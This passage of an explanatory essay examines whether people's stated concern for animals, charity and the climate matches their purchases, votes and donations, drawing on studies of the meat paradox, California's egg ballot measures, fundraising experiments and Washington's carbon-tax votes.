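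These answers alone don't show that people are rationalizing, though researchers often call them rationalizations. A person asked for a justification will usually give one, even if the subject has never made them uncomfortable. "It's delicious" may be an honest report of what the person would lose by giving up meat, which is one of the ordinary explanations for Dana's purchase, rather than an excuse. "Necessary" is a factual claim, and someone who sincerely believes that meat is necessary has a good reason to eat it. Piazza and colleagues found that people who endorsed the 4Ns more saw less of a moral problem in eating meat, but we would expect that whether or not the reasons are sincere.

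Avoiding information is harder to explain away, because people do it before anyone has asked them to defend themselves. In *Willful Ignorance* (2017), the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk describes an online survey of 1,000 people in Oklahoma that he ran with Eryn Bell and Bailey Norwood. About a third admitted to being willfully ignorant about pork production. When offered a picture of how farms house pregnant hogs, a third chose a blank screen instead, and one of the reasons was to avoid guilt. Farmer's Weekly's *Animal welfare* cites a Dutch study in which about 27 percent of consumers said they ignored information about meat production, although they thought people should care about the ethics of farming animals.

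Most of the Oklahomans chose to see the hogs, and presumably most of them eat meat. Avoidance therefore can't explain why the majority keep eating it.

The best evidence on the minority who do avoid information comes from *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* (Epperson and Gerster, 2026), which combined a laboratory experiment with data from university canteens. It found that willful ignorance about farming practices increased how much intensively farmed meat people ate. People who preferred to avoid the evidence, even though it was free, responded especially strongly when they did see it, which suggests that they had not avoided it out of boredom. But within two weeks they were eating as before.

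Gradidge and colleagues describe another study in which discomfort about meat and willingness to eat less of it also fell within two weeks. Participants had come to doubt the information or to compare meat with worse things.

### Do excuses show that people care?

Some people avoid pictures of where meat comes from, or insist that eating it is natural, normal, necessary and nice. People don't do this with carrots. If people make excuses for eating meat, some part of them seems to think it needs excusing, because someone indifferent to animals would have no need for excuses. On this argument, the mechanisms of the meat paradox are evidence that the concern people express in polls is real.

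The argument works better for some of the mechanisms than for others. People who give reasons to a researcher may only want to seem reasonable to someone who might disapprove, and they could want that without caring about animals at all. Choosing a blank screen alone at home is better evidence, because there is less reputation to protect. Even then, the person may only want to avoid feeling guilty, which the blank screen achieves, whereas someone who cares about the hog wants it to have more room. But a person who avoids the picture out of guilt does at least accept that there is something to feel guilty about.

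If most people feel no discomfort about eating animals, excuses can't explain why they go on doing it. Gradidge and colleagues reviewed 73 articles and counted 70 as supporting the meat paradox, but only five of those 70 measured discomfort directly. The review also included only articles that examined ways of reducing dissonance, so the high count is weaker evidence than it seems.

In the other three articles, meat eaters seemed to feel no conflict. In one, people held contradictory views about animals without discomfort, such as moral concern for octopuses but none for kangaroos. In another, environmental researchers gave practical reasons for eating meat, and in the third, people didn't know about its drawbacks. Gradidge and colleagues suggest that all of these, even the ignorance, could be strategies for avoiding dissonance. That may be true for some people, but it makes the theory very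 hard to test. If discomfort is evidence of dissonance, and a lack of discomfort is evidence that a strategy has worked, then nothing meat eaters say about their feelings could count against the theory.

Bastian and colleagues accept that many meat eaters don't feel dissonance every time they eat a steak. They suggest that repeated conflicts gradually change how a person sees food animals, until the person feels little conflict. Cultures may also pass on a way of seeing animals that prevents the conflict. Dana may have learned her way of seeing them from her parents and the supermarket, without ever feeling guilty enough to need it. In that case, neither her calm at the meat counter nor her way of thinking about chicken shows whether she cares about animals.

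*Disentangling the Meat Paradox* (2026), a review, distinguishes ambivalence from dissonance and attributes some of the field's seemingly contradictory findings to earlier failures to separate the two. People are ambivalent when they become aware of a conflict within a single attitude, such as liking the taste of meat but disliking the suffering it causes. Dissonance is a conflict between an attitude and a commitment. Dana may be ambivalent while she looks at the chicken, and feel dissonance once she has promised to cook it for her family. A vegetarian who loves the smell of bacon can be ambivalent without acting inconsistently.

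The distinction between ambivalence and dissonance also affects what we can infer about people's values. An ambivalent person may have weighed both sides without settling on a view, in which case her purchase doesn't contradict one. Only dissonance implies that she has already committed to something that conflicts with her attitude, and such a commitment is much harder to detect in a survey.

Even if the excuses do come from real concern, they show only that the concern is strong enough to make people look away from a picture or think slightly less of a cow. Both are easy to do and make people feel better, but neither helps the animals. We can't tell from this whether the same people would pay an extra dollar, or ten, for meat from better-kept animals.

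The excuses might also disappear if acting well became easier. The students who expected apples had read the same instructions and written the same kind of essay as the others, and they hardly changed their view of the animals. Perhaps people don't make excuses when they have nothing to defend. But an excuse that someone has repeated for thirty years may have become a sincere belief. A person who thinks eating meat is fine because it is natural could reject cultivated meat as unnatural, even at half the price.

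### Accepting slaughter but not cruelty

Many meat eaters would say there is no paradox, because they want animals to live well but don't think it's wrong to kill them for food. Philosophers call this kind of view animal welfarism. In *A multidimensional measure of animal ethics orientation*, Lund, Kondrup and Sandøe (2019) identified four broad views of animals among the Danish public: two forms of welfarism, a belief in animal rights, and a view that puts human interests first.

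The answers Leach and colleagues collected fit this reading well. In their first two experiments, British meat eaters rated the mental capacities of farm animals at about 5.2 out of 7 and the animals' suffering in slaughterhouses at between 4.7 and 5. Yet they rated the wrongness of eating meat at only about 3, on a scale where 1 meant "not at all". Most of them seem to have believed that the animals think and suffer and that eating meat is still more or less acceptable. If they were hiding the facts from themselves so they could eat meat comfortably, they did so only partly.

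Welfarism also helps explain the experiments. Bastian's second study compared an animal that would graze with one that would go to slaughter, and neither was in a cage. Welfarists accept slaughter, so they have little reason to feel uneasy, and the effect was small. That there was any effect suggests that perhaps killing bothers people a little more than their stated view implies. The Oklahoma survey and the canteen study were about how farms keep animals, which is what welfarists object to, and in those studies people looked away or changed what they ate for a while. In another experiment, which Gradidge and colleagues cite, people ate less of the meat when it was labelled factory farmed than when it was labelled humanely farmed.

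But welfarism only justifies eating animals that have lived well, so a welfarist who buys ordinary factory-farmed chicken still has a gap between attitude and behavior. Some don't know it because they assume the chicken had a good life. This may be an honest mistake, or they may have deliberately avoided checking, and labels with pictures of red barns make both easy.

If Dana is a welfarist, acting on her view would be much easier than becoming a vegetarian. She could go on eating chicken, cook the same meals and avoid arguments with her family. She would only have to find out which farms treat their birds well and pay what they charge. *Moral Convictions and Meat Consumption* notes that concern about animal welfare leads some people to buy such meat. In people who share that concern but buy ordinary meat, the meat paradox results from the difference in price and from not reading the label.

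## Why do people vote to ban products they buy?

Many shoppers who won't pay extra for kinder farming will vote for a law that makes them pay it. In November 2018, Californians easily passed Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens and set minimum space for breeding pigs and veal calves. Yet cage-free eggs made up only 14 percent of the eggs Californians consumed, according to the retail data in Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*. The *vote-buy gap* is the share of people voting to ban a product minus the share who already buy the alternative.

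The size of California's gap depends on whose figures we use. Vukina and colleagues put the yes vote at 61 percent, which is roughly the average across precincts when small ones count as much as large ones. The statewide result was 63 percent, as Woolley (2026) reports in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*. Woolley also gives a higher cage-free share, 25 percent, plus another 5 percent for eggs with other premium welfare labels. So the gap was somewhere between 33 and 49 points.

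Californians had done much the same thing ten years earlier, in 2008. Proposition 2 required farms to give hens, pregnant pigs and veal calves enough room to turn around, lie down and stretch their limbs. Lusk's *Do Food Consumers Vote Differently Than They Shop?* reports that 63.5 percent of voters approved it when cage-free eggs had less than 5 percent of the retail market. The measure covered only farms inside California, so in 2010 the legislature extended the standard to all eggs sold in the state. Both laws took effect in 2015. The state's space rule allowed large shared cages until Proposition 12 banned them.

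Vukina and colleagues collect estimates of how much the 2015 rules raised egg prices, which range from 14 to 70 percent. Californians had therefore been paying for the first law for almost four years when they approved a stricter one by about the same margin. Some may not have known why their eggs cost more, although the official 2018 voter guide mentioned a price increase of 30 percent.

### How the same person can do both

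Vukina and colleagues argue that a person can buy caged eggs and vote to ban them without changing her mind in between. In their model, everyone buys one dozen eggs, either caged at price p₁ or cage-free at a higher price p₂. Having eggs is worth u to each person. Every dozen caged eggs that anyone buys bothers her by an amount λ (lambda), measured in dollars, and λ is zero for people who don't care about hens. If N₁ other people buy caged eggs, the possible outcomes are worth this much to her:

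| Outcome | Value to her |
| --- | --- |
| No ban, and she buys caged eggs | u − p₁ − λ(N₁ + 1) |
| No ban, and she buys cage-free eggs | u − p₂ − λN₁ |
| A ban, so everyone buys cage-free eggs | u − p₂ |

In the shop, Dana compares the first two rows. She can't change what other people buy, so λN₁ appears in both rows and cancels out. She buys cage-free only if λ, the harm she feels from a single dozen, is greater than the price premium, p₂ − p₁.

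If she normally buys caged eggs, her vote depends on how the first row compares with the last. A ban would remove the harm from all N₁ + 1 dozen, while she would pay the premium on only one, so she gains if λ is greater than (p₂ − p₁)/(N₁ + 1). With a million other buyers and a premium of $1, this threshold is about one ten-thousandth of a cent. Practically everyone who cares about hens at all should therefore vote yes, including people who already buy cage-free eggs, because they would pay nothing extra.

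As an illustration, suppose the premium is $1 and 39 percent of people don't care about hens. Among the other 61 percent, λ is spread evenly between zero and $1.30. They then divide as follows:

| Harm felt per dozen (λ) | Share of people | In the shop | On the ballot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 39% | Caged | No |
| Up to $1 | 47% | Caged | Yes |
| $1 to $1.30 | 14% | Cage-free | Yes |

In the model, about 14 percent of people buy cage-free eggs and 61 percent vote for the ban, which is close to what happened in California. The match doesn't confirm the model, since a model with two adjustable numbers can be made to match two percentages. But it shows that a 47-point gap can arise without people contradicting themselves, and without hypocrisy, confusion or weak will.

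On this account, Dana is waiting for others to pay, as she may have been when she bought the cheap chicken, and her yes vote means she would pay the premium if everyone else had to. In a survey that gave more than 3,500 people hypothetical choices, which Lusk summarizes in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, close to 20 percent described themselves this way, saying they would vote for a law to address a social problem but would not donate to the cause themselves.

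The formula can't be taken literally, because it implies that someone who would pay ten cents to spare the hens behind one dozen eggs would pay $100,000 to spare the hens behind a million dozen. Real concern must grow much more slowly than the number of hens. But the argument still works for anyone who would pay more than the premium to end the sale of caged eggs across the state, and less than the premium to avoid buying caged eggs herself.

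### What the California votes can test

To test the model, Vukina and colleagues matched the votes in 18,837 precincts with egg sales in nearby stores. On average, cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more per dozen and the gap was 47 points. The gap was larger where the premium was higher, as the model predicts. It was smaller where more voters had registered with right-leaning parties, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the share of people who don't care about hens. Party registration mattered far more than price. The gap was about 11 points smaller where right-leaning registration was one standard deviation higher, but only about 1 point larger where the premium was one standard deviation higher.

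Most other explanations of the gap would predict these results too. A high premium discourages people from buying cage-free eggs whatever their reasons for voting, and conservatives were less likely to vote for the ban. One result seems to contradict the model, which predicts a smaller gap where people's concern for hens varies more. The researchers used variety in education as one stand-in for variety in concern. Their index rises as people's schooling becomes more alike, so its negative coefficient means the gap was larger where schooling varied more.

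The model also predicts a larger gap in a larger market, because a ban then removes more harm for the same premium. Vukina (2022) cited larger gaps in precincts with more registered voters as support for this prediction in *Cost of Animal Welfare Regulation, Ballot Initiatives, and the Vote-Buy Gap*, an account of an earlier version of the research. The 2025 paper rightly drops the claim. The ban applied statewide, so every precinct was voting on the same market.

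Woolley tested whether people were less likely to support the ban where it would cost them more. From supermarket sales, Woolley estimated that the typical shopper was willing to pay 11 cents extra for a dozen cage-free eggs, which actually cost about $1.06 extra. Woolley found that higher costs reduced support after limiting the comparison to price differences that came from supermarket chains' stocking habits elsewhere. Without this adjustment, precincts facing higher costs seemed no less likely to support the ban. Stores may charge more for cage-free eggs where people like them, and those people probably also favored the ban, which would hide any effect of cost.

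From these results, Woolley calculates that Proposition 12 was worth about $20 a year to the typical voter, with about $17 for better treatment of hens across the state and $2.60 for the voter's own eggs. These amounts are much easier to believe than $100,000. Americans each eat about 25 dozen eggs a year, so the premium would cost a caged-egg buyer roughly $26. The decision was close for many of these buyers, and Woolley's figures imply that a little under half of them voted yes.

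The finding that voters considered the price depends on the adjustment, though. Chains that stock a lot of cage-free eggs may choose to open stores where people already sympathize with hens. Those places would then have lower premiums and more yes votes even if no voter had thought about the price. Woolley controlled for politics, income and education, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The $17 could also reflect either concern for the hens or the pleasure of taking their side, and the method can't distinguish between them.

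### Banning a cookie

Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) recreated the gap with real food and real money in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*. Lusk describes the design in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* Participants first chose between a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, and nothing. They then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their group, which had either about five or about fifty members. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

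In the control condition, about 80 percent of the people who had just chosen a snack with caged eggs voted to ban it. The researchers compared each person's vote with the same person's purchase, so differences between voters and shoppers can't explain this result. Those differences could explain part of the gap in a real election, where many shoppers don't vote and vegans can vote to ban caged eggs without ever buying eggs.

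Shoppers may also think their eggs are already cage-free. *Why don't people vote like they shop?* reports a survey in which Lusk asked members of the public why Californians had voted for Proposition 2 while buying caged eggs. The most common explanation was a lack of information, given by 27 percent, while 14 percent blamed the price and 46 percent had no real answer. Hardly anyone suggested that shoppers were leaving the cost to others. These answers are weak evidence because respondents were mostly guessing about strangers, but the experiment also gave the information account some support. Still, a lack of information can't explain the whole gap. When labels clearly showed participants which eggs were in each cookie, the share voting for the ban was still 15 to 20 points higher than the share of purchases made with cage-free eggs.

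The researchers varied the size of the groups to test the public-good account, which predicts more support for a ban that covers more people. If everyone else buys the caged-egg cookie, the numbers from the illustration above imply that about 52 percent of people would vote yes in a group of five and 60 percent in a group of fifty. But Lusk reports that the gap was larger in the small groups.

This result weakens the public-good account, but less than it seems to. Fifty cookies contain only a few eggs, so the ban made almost no difference to any hen in groups of either size. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether Californians wanted to change the lives of millions of hens. But the public-good account still doesn't explain why 80 percent voted for the ban, because people who cared only about results had very little reason to give up a cheap cookie.

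After the ban, between 22 and 43 percent of those who had bought a cookie bought nothing, depending on the condition. Any who had voted for the ban were willing to give up the cheap cookie but not to pay for the expensive one. Egg producers worry about losing customers in the same way, although eggs are harder to give up than a cookie. Using an official estimate of how shoppers respond to egg prices, Woolley calculates that a 30 percent price increase would reduce a person's consumption from 25 dozen eggs a year to about 24 dozen. Most Californians who ate eggs and voted for their state's ban therefore ended up paying for it.

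### Voting as a citizen

Paul and colleagues found little support for the other explanations, which left the possibility that people want different things when they vote than when they shop. Economists call this the *citizen-consumer distinction*. Dana thinks about what California should allow when she votes and about her family's breakfast when she shops. In the Vukina model, by contrast, she wants the same things in both situations, and only her options differ.

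Votes and purchases on other subjects partly support each view. In 1976, 64 percent of Michigan voters approved compulsory deposits on drink containers, when returnable containers made up less than 15 percent of beer purchases and less than 25 percent of soft-drink purchases. This fits the public-good account, because returning one bottle does little to reduce litter across a state. In research on animal cloning by Kate Brooks and Lusk, however, people's private choices showed stronger preferences than their support for a ban did, according to *A Vote-Buy Behavior Gap*, a blog post by Lusk. Someone who mainly dislikes the idea of eating cloned meat can simply not buy it.

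Restaurant hygiene is harder to explain in this way. In *Voting or Buying*, Alphonce, Alfnes and Sharma (2013) asked some people what they would pay for better food safety as voters and others what they would pay as customers. The voters offered more, although a safe meal mostly benefits the person who eats it. They may have been thinking of other diners, or they may have found it easier to be generous when they weren't about to pay.

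*Expressive voting* means voting to affirm a value or an identity rather than to change the result. Suppose the egg ban would cost Dana $25 a year and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome. Voting yes then costs her, on average, a four-hundredth of a cent. The expected benefit to the hens shrinks by the same factor, so if she cared only about results, she would vote the same way in a village as in a state. But if voting for the decent option gives her even a cent's worth of satisfaction, that outweighs the expected cost in a state election. On a committee of five, her vote is far more likely to decide the outcome, so the expected cost could exceed her satisfaction and she might vote against the ban.

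Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, conclude that the option voters consider morally better is more likely to win in a large electorate than in a small one, even if people's preferences are the same in both. As a single vote matters less, people give more weight to doing what they think is right. The people who vote are also increasingly those who get the most satisfaction from it. Their laboratory experiment was consistent with this theory. Differences in who turned out probably had little effect on the Proposition 12 result, because the race for governor was on the same ballot. Woolley finds that, on average, the proposition received about 95 percent as many votes as were cast for governor.

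The cookie experiment also fits this theory poorly. If the other members of a group are equally likely to vote either way, one vote decides the result three times in eight in a group of five and about one time in nine in a group of fifty. Expressive voters should have been more willing to ban the cookie in the larger groups, but the gap was larger in the smaller ones. Perhaps people enjoy voting for the decent option so much that a few cents and a cookie don't matter to them in groups of either size. People who know researchers are watching may also want to look decent, whatever the group size.

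People may also vote to impress themselves. *Self-Signaling in Voting* (Mechtenberg, Perino and colleagues, 2023) studied a Swiss ballot held later in the same month as Proposition 12. The measure would have subsidized farmers who left their cows' horns intact instead of burning out the horn buds. The money would have come from other farm subsidies, so the measure would not have raised taxes or food prices. Supporters said dehorning was cruel, and opponents warned that farmers would tie up horned cows to stop them from injuring one another.

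Before the vote, the researchers told some participants about evidence that good-hearted people tend to be good to animals. This should have made a yes vote more flattering to anyone who believed the measure would help cows. Afterwards, 40.0 percent of this group said they had voted yes, compared with 36.4 percent of those who got no message. Controlling for people's earlier attitudes and other characteristics, the difference was 6.8 points. The message didn't change which arguments people chose to read, and most read both sides. But those who received it found the arguments for the measure more convincing. Mechtenberg and colleagues infer that people judged these arguments generously because they wanted to think well of themselves.

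Another message, which said that people who care about animals are not necessarily kind-hearted, had no detectable effect. That is a little surprising if self-image matters, but this message was much weaker than the flattering one. The votes were self-reported, by only 768 people. The flattering message may also have worked by drawing attention to animals or by hinting at the answer the researchers wanted. Self-image probably moves some votes, but an effect of a few points would explain only a small part of California's gap.

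The Swiss result also shows the limits of expressive voting. Almost everyone could vote yes without giving anything up, and doing so let them feel kind, yet the measure lost, with 45.3 percent in favor. In a survey after the ballot, about half of those who voted no agreed that the measure supported the dignity of farm animals, so they must have cared about something besides taking the animals' side. Voters have also rejected much stricter animal-welfare measures, so describing a ban as kind is not enough to pass it.

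### Reading Dana's vote and her purchase

If Dana read the label, we can infer from her purchase that keeping the hens that laid one dozen eggs out of cages was worth less to her than the cage-free premium. We can't infer what she would pay to get hens out of cages across California, because no shop sells that. So it is a mistake to treat her purchase as the measure of how much she cares about hens, though people arguing about these laws often do.

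A voter decides on a rule for the whole state, but she can answer only yes or no. A yes from someone who would pay $30 a year looks the same as a yes from someone who would pay $3,000, or from someone who would pay only $5 but likes feeling that she supports the hens. Votes like the last one can exaggerate concern. Proposition 12 is still decent evidence that many Californians would accept a cost of about $25 a year if everyone shared it, because they had already lived with Proposition 2 and the price increase was in the voter guide.

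A vote on whether to bring back cages would be a better test, because people now know what the ban costs them. No state has held one, but researchers have asked 3,000 egg consumers in California, Massachusetts and Nevada how much they would need to save on eggs to vote to lift their state's ban. According to Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?*, about a third said no saving would be enough. The remaining Californians wanted an average of $1.34 off a price of $4.58, which is similar to the premium most shoppers had declined to pay in 2018.

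These answers are hypothetical, and people often demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. Still, the answers are what we would expect from someone who wouldn't pay the premium alone but doesn't much mind paying it along with everyone else. However, few households would notice an extra $25 a year. Carbon taxes are a harder test because voters have to accept larger bills for a shared benefit.

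## Is there a similar gap in charity and climate action?

Americans who donate to charity think they give far more than they do. When the research firm Grey Matter asked donors to estimate their giving, their guesses were on average 277 percent higher than their actual donations, according to The NonProfit Times' *When asked, Donors Overestimate Their Largesse*. Donors gave an average of 1.22 percent of household income in 2025, down from 1.95 percent in 2017. The median was 0.4 percent, according to NonProfit PRO's *Average American Donor Thinks They Give More Than They Do*.

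These figures leave out gifts to places of worship, so any donors who counted them in their guesses were less mistaken than they seem. Still, a donor who believes she gives 4 or 5 percent of her income has no reason to think she is falling short, much like the shoppers who assume their meat comes from humane farms.

People also overstate what they would give. *Individual Determinants of Hypothetical Bias in Charitable Giving* describes an experiment in which 1,650 Americans read about a fictional charity that ran refugee camps. They tended to be more generous with a hypothetical gift in the future than with a real gift on the spot. The requests differed in timing as well as in whether the money was real, so the lack of real money may not be the whole explanation. People may also find a future gift easier to promise, even when they know they will have to pay.

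### How much do people exaggerate?

*Hypothetical bias* is people's tendency to say they would pay or give more when no money changes hands than when the money is real. It became an expensive problem after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, when lawyers had to put a value on cleaning up the oil and protecting Alaska's wildlife. A clean coastline has no market price, so economists had to ask people what one was worth to them.

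*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) is a meta-analysis of 131 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they paid in a realistic setting, such as a classroom laid out like a shop. On average, people said they would pay about twice as much as they did (Crane, 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*).

An average can mislead here because a few studies found very large exaggeration. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, an earlier paper by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, covered 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The mean ratio of stated to real payments was 2.60, but the median was 1.35, and the highest was 25. The bias also grew with the amount. Murphy and colleagues predict that someone who says they would pay $10 will pay about $10, while someone who says $32.50 will pay about half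 of that. They found weak evidence that people exaggerate more about public goods than about things they would own. For consumer goods alone, Schmidt and Bijmolt estimated an average bias of 21 percent in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*.

In Penn and Hu's analysis, warning people that respondents tend to exaggerate, and asking them not to, removed 41 percent of the bias. Asking people how certain they were of their answers, and counting a yes only if they were certain enough, removed 99 percent. This suggests that most of the exaggeration comes from people who are unsure and lean toward yes, much like those who lean toward a slaughterhouse ban when a survey offers no neutral option. But researchers choose the cut-off for certainty, and some may have picked the one that made stated and real payments match.

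Some experiments find no bias. In a *dictator game*, one person decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has no say. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024), in *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, had 1,195 people split £1 online. One group split real money, another split hypothetical money, and a third had a one-in-ten chance of being paid. Average giving did not differ significantly between the groups. Perhaps £1 is too little for people to exaggerate about, which would fit what Murphy and colleagues found for small amounts. Some people in the hypothetical group may also have expected to be paid. In a later test with 299 people, reported in *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, many participants who had read standard hypothetical instructions expected real money.

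If people exaggerated what they would give by a factor of two, much of their stated concern would still be real. Someone who says she would give $100 and then gives $50 does care about the charity. But in all these experiments, a researcher presents people with the choice. Outside the laboratory, many people give only when someone asks them, and some would rather not have been asked.

### Wanting to help and not wanting to refuse

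A person who gives $5 to a fundraiser at her door may want to help, or to avoid the discomfort of saying no. *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) describes an experiment that tried to tell these motives apart by letting people avoid the fundraiser. Between April and October 2008, solicitors visited 7,668 households in towns near Chicago. Some collected for a well-known local children's hospital and others for an out-of-state hurricane research center that few residents had heard of.

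In a simplified version of their model, a household that answers the door chooses the gift g that gives the highest value of

u(W − g) + a·v(g) − s(g)

The first term is the value of the money the household keeps from its wealth W. The second is the satisfaction it gets from helping, where a measures how much it cares about the charity. The last term, s(g), is the discomfort of giving too little while the solicitor is standing there. The discomfort is greatest for a gift of zero, shrinks as the gift grows, and disappears once the gift reaches a socially acceptable amount. People who aren't home when the solicitor comes don't feel it.

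Some households had no warning of the visit. Others found a flyer on the doorknob a day earlier with the time. A third group's flyer also had a box to check if they did not want a visit. Households that give because they care would make sure they were home, or mail a check if they couldn't be. Those that give mainly to avoid refusing would hide and mail nothing.

Some people avoided the visit when they had received a flyer. Without a flyer, 41 percent of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced this share by 9 percent, and the flyer with the box by 23 percent. The plain flyer had no clear effect on the number of givers, but the flyer with the box reduced it by 28 percent for the hospital and about 40 percent for the research center. Nearly all of the decline was in gifts of $10 or less. Only one of the 7,668 households gave by mail or online.

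The result for the hospital is less certain than the percentages suggest. In the raw figures, 7.9 percent of households with the box gave to the hospital, compared with 6.8 percent of those with no flyer. Giving was lower with the box only after the researchers adjusted for differences between solicitors, dates and places, and the estimate for the hospital alone is too imprecise to rule out that the box had no effect. The combined estimate for both charities is more certain.

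DellaVigna and colleagues estimate from these patterns and related experiments that refusing in person felt about as bad as losing $3.75 when the hospital was asking and $1.44 when the research center was. They also estimate that half of the people who gave would have preferred to avoid the visit. So a gift can exaggerate a person's concern, just as a survey answer can. But larger gifts did not fall when people could opt out, so they probably came from people who wanted to help. Most of the households that hid probably gave to other charities they liked better.

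In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) offer a kinder explanation of why people avoid fundraisers. They worked with the Salvation Army, a Christian charity whose volunteers ring bells outside American shops before Christmas. For four days in December 2009, bell ringers stood at one or both of the main doors of a supermarket near Boston. They only rang the bell in some periods, and in others they also tried to make eye contact, wished shoppers a merry Christmas and said "Please give today."

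Almost nobody avoided the silent bell ringers. When a ringer stood at only one door, speaking to shoppers raised the number of givers by 55 percent and the amount they gave by 69 percent, but it also led nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door to go in or out another way. Donations ranged from about $0.33 a minute with one silent ringer to $0.99 with two who spoke.

Andreoni and colleagues argue that many of the people who avoided the request were sympathetic. A shopper who knows that a direct appeal will move her may take the other door, just as a dieter who can't resist chocolate cake stays out of the bakery. Someone who felt nothing for the poor could walk past the bell without discomfort. This resembles the argument that people who look away from pictures of caged hogs must feel there is something to be guilty about.

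However, even a selfish shopper may dislike refusing a person who has just greeted her. Andreoni and colleagues accept that the social-pressure model can also explain their results if a spoken request creates more pressure than a bell. Most of the avoiders probably weren't trying to stop themselves from giving, either. When the only ringer spoke, people gave on roughly 11 percent of passes through that door. If those who took another route were at all similar, most of them would have refused.

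The researchers overlooked a third entrance during the experiment, so they had to infer how many people used it from the drop in traffic at the other two. In 2013 they returned to count shoppers on days without bell ringers, and found nothing in the store's normal traffic that could explain the drop. A later replication also found that people avoided the request.

If Dana shops there, she might give $5 on Monday, when a bell ringer speaks to her, and use the far door on Tuesday. Her income and her opinion of the Salvation Army are the same on both days. An observer who saw only Monday would overestimate how much she wants to give, and one who saw only Tuesday might think she didn't care.

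### What people say they would pay for the climate

Most people worldwide say they would give up part of their income to limit climate change. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would contribute 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre et al., 2024) reports that 69 percent said yes. Another 6 percent said they would give a smaller share, and 26 percent said they would give nothing. Even more people, 89 percent, wanted their government to do more, an answer that committed them to less.

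One percent is two and a half times what the median American donor gives to all nonprofits apart from places of worship. The question also did not specify who would collect the money, what it would pay for or whether anyone else would contribute.

Drilled, a climate news outlet, asked whether such answers are sincere, and reports that researchers routinely check them against real donations. Andre and colleagues did this with about 2,000 Americans. Those who said they would give 1 percent of their income donated 43 percent more to a climate charity than those who said they wouldn't. The answer therefore predicts behavior, but not very strongly, since the unwilling still donated about $70 for every $100 the willing donated. People could clearly say no and still have some concern about the climate, and saying yes did not imply much more concern.

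German evidence is less flattering. Löschel, Sturm and Vogt (2013), in *The demand for climate protection*, gave residents of Mannheim €40 that they could spend on European Union emission allowances. The researchers withdrew every allowance that participants bought. A company needs one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and the EU limits the total number, so each withdrawal should cut emissions by a tonne.

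The median participant was willing to pay nothing, and the mean was about €12 per tonne. Löschel and colleagues call this fairly small compared with what people had stated in earlier surveys. Green Party voters bought more than others. People also bought more when the researchers certified the reduction, apparently because a certificate was good for their reputation.

A mean of €12 still shows some concern, because the benefit of emitting one tonne less is spread over the whole world and a self-interested buyer in Mannheim would pay almost nothing for it. But only a minority showed this concern, whereas in the global survey more than two thirds of humanity seemed to share it. Some of those who bought nothing may have doubted that withdrawing a permit does any good, and a question about "fighting global warming" does not raise that doubt.

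### Two votes on a carbon tax

A carbon tax charges for each ton of carbon dioxide that fuels release, so it raises the price of gasoline and heating. Washington State held the first two American votes on one, in 2016 and 2018. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, studied both. (Pigou was the economist who proposed taxing activities that harm others.)

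In national surveys before the votes, 50 percent of Americans supported taxing carbon-based fuels in 2016, and 68 percent supported making fossil-fuel companies pay a carbon tax in 2018. The second wording may have been more popular because it said someone else would pay. Polls within Washington were less favorable, as reported in the Daily Herald's *Poll* for October 2016 and Cascade PBS's *Poll* (2018) for October 2018.

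| | Initiative 732 (2016) | Initiative 1631 (2018) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting price per ton | $15 | $15 |
| Use of the money | Lower sales and business taxes, rebates for low-income workers | Clean energy, water, forests and communities |
| State poll in October | 40% yes, 32% no, 28% undecided | 50% yes, 36% no, 14% undecided |
| Result | 40.75% yes | 43.44% yes |
| Spending by supporters | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
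| Spending by opponents | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |

The 2016 state poll was almost exactly right about the share voting yes, but the undecided voters seem to have voted almost entirely no. If the pollster had left them out, as the slaughterhouse survey left out people with no opinion, the poll would have shown 56 percent in favor of a measure that lost by almost 19 points. In 2018, fewer voters were undecided, and some people who had said yes in October must also have changed their minds or stayed home.

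Anderson and colleagues surveyed Americans the day before and the day of the 2018 election. Support for the 2018 measure was about 20 points lower among Washington residents than among people in other states with similar politics and demographics, and they estimate that the two campaigns caused this gap. The two groups did not differ this way on eleven other environmental policies. A carbon tax seems to lose many of its supporters once people have to consider it seriously.

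Oil companies paid for much of the opposition in 2018, so voters may have been misled about the tax or frightened of it. But in 2016 supporters spent more than twice as much as opponents, and their measure did slightly worse than the one in 2018. That was partly because many environmental groups opposed the 2016 measure or refused to back it, since they wanted the revenue to go to green jobs and poorer communities. Some of the people who voted no must have cared a great deal about the climate.

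Support also tends to fall for initiatives that have nothing to do with carbon. In 2018, KUOW's *Will Washington lead the nation on a carbon tax this November?* noted that a measure typically needs more than 50 percent support in October to pass in November. People who are unsure may vote no because it keeps things as they are. In November 2024, this habit would have helped the climate, because voting no meant keeping the carbon market, and so the carbon price, that the legislature had created in 2021. About 62 percent of Washington voters rejected the repeal. Voters may also have become more willing to pay, but the change is too large to attribute to concern alone.

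The tax would have cost voters about as much as people tell pollsters they would give. Anderson and colleagues calculate an average cost of $266 per person a year before any rebates, or 1 percent of income for a family of three earning $80,000. In the richest fifth of countries in the global survey, 62 percent of people said they would contribute that share.

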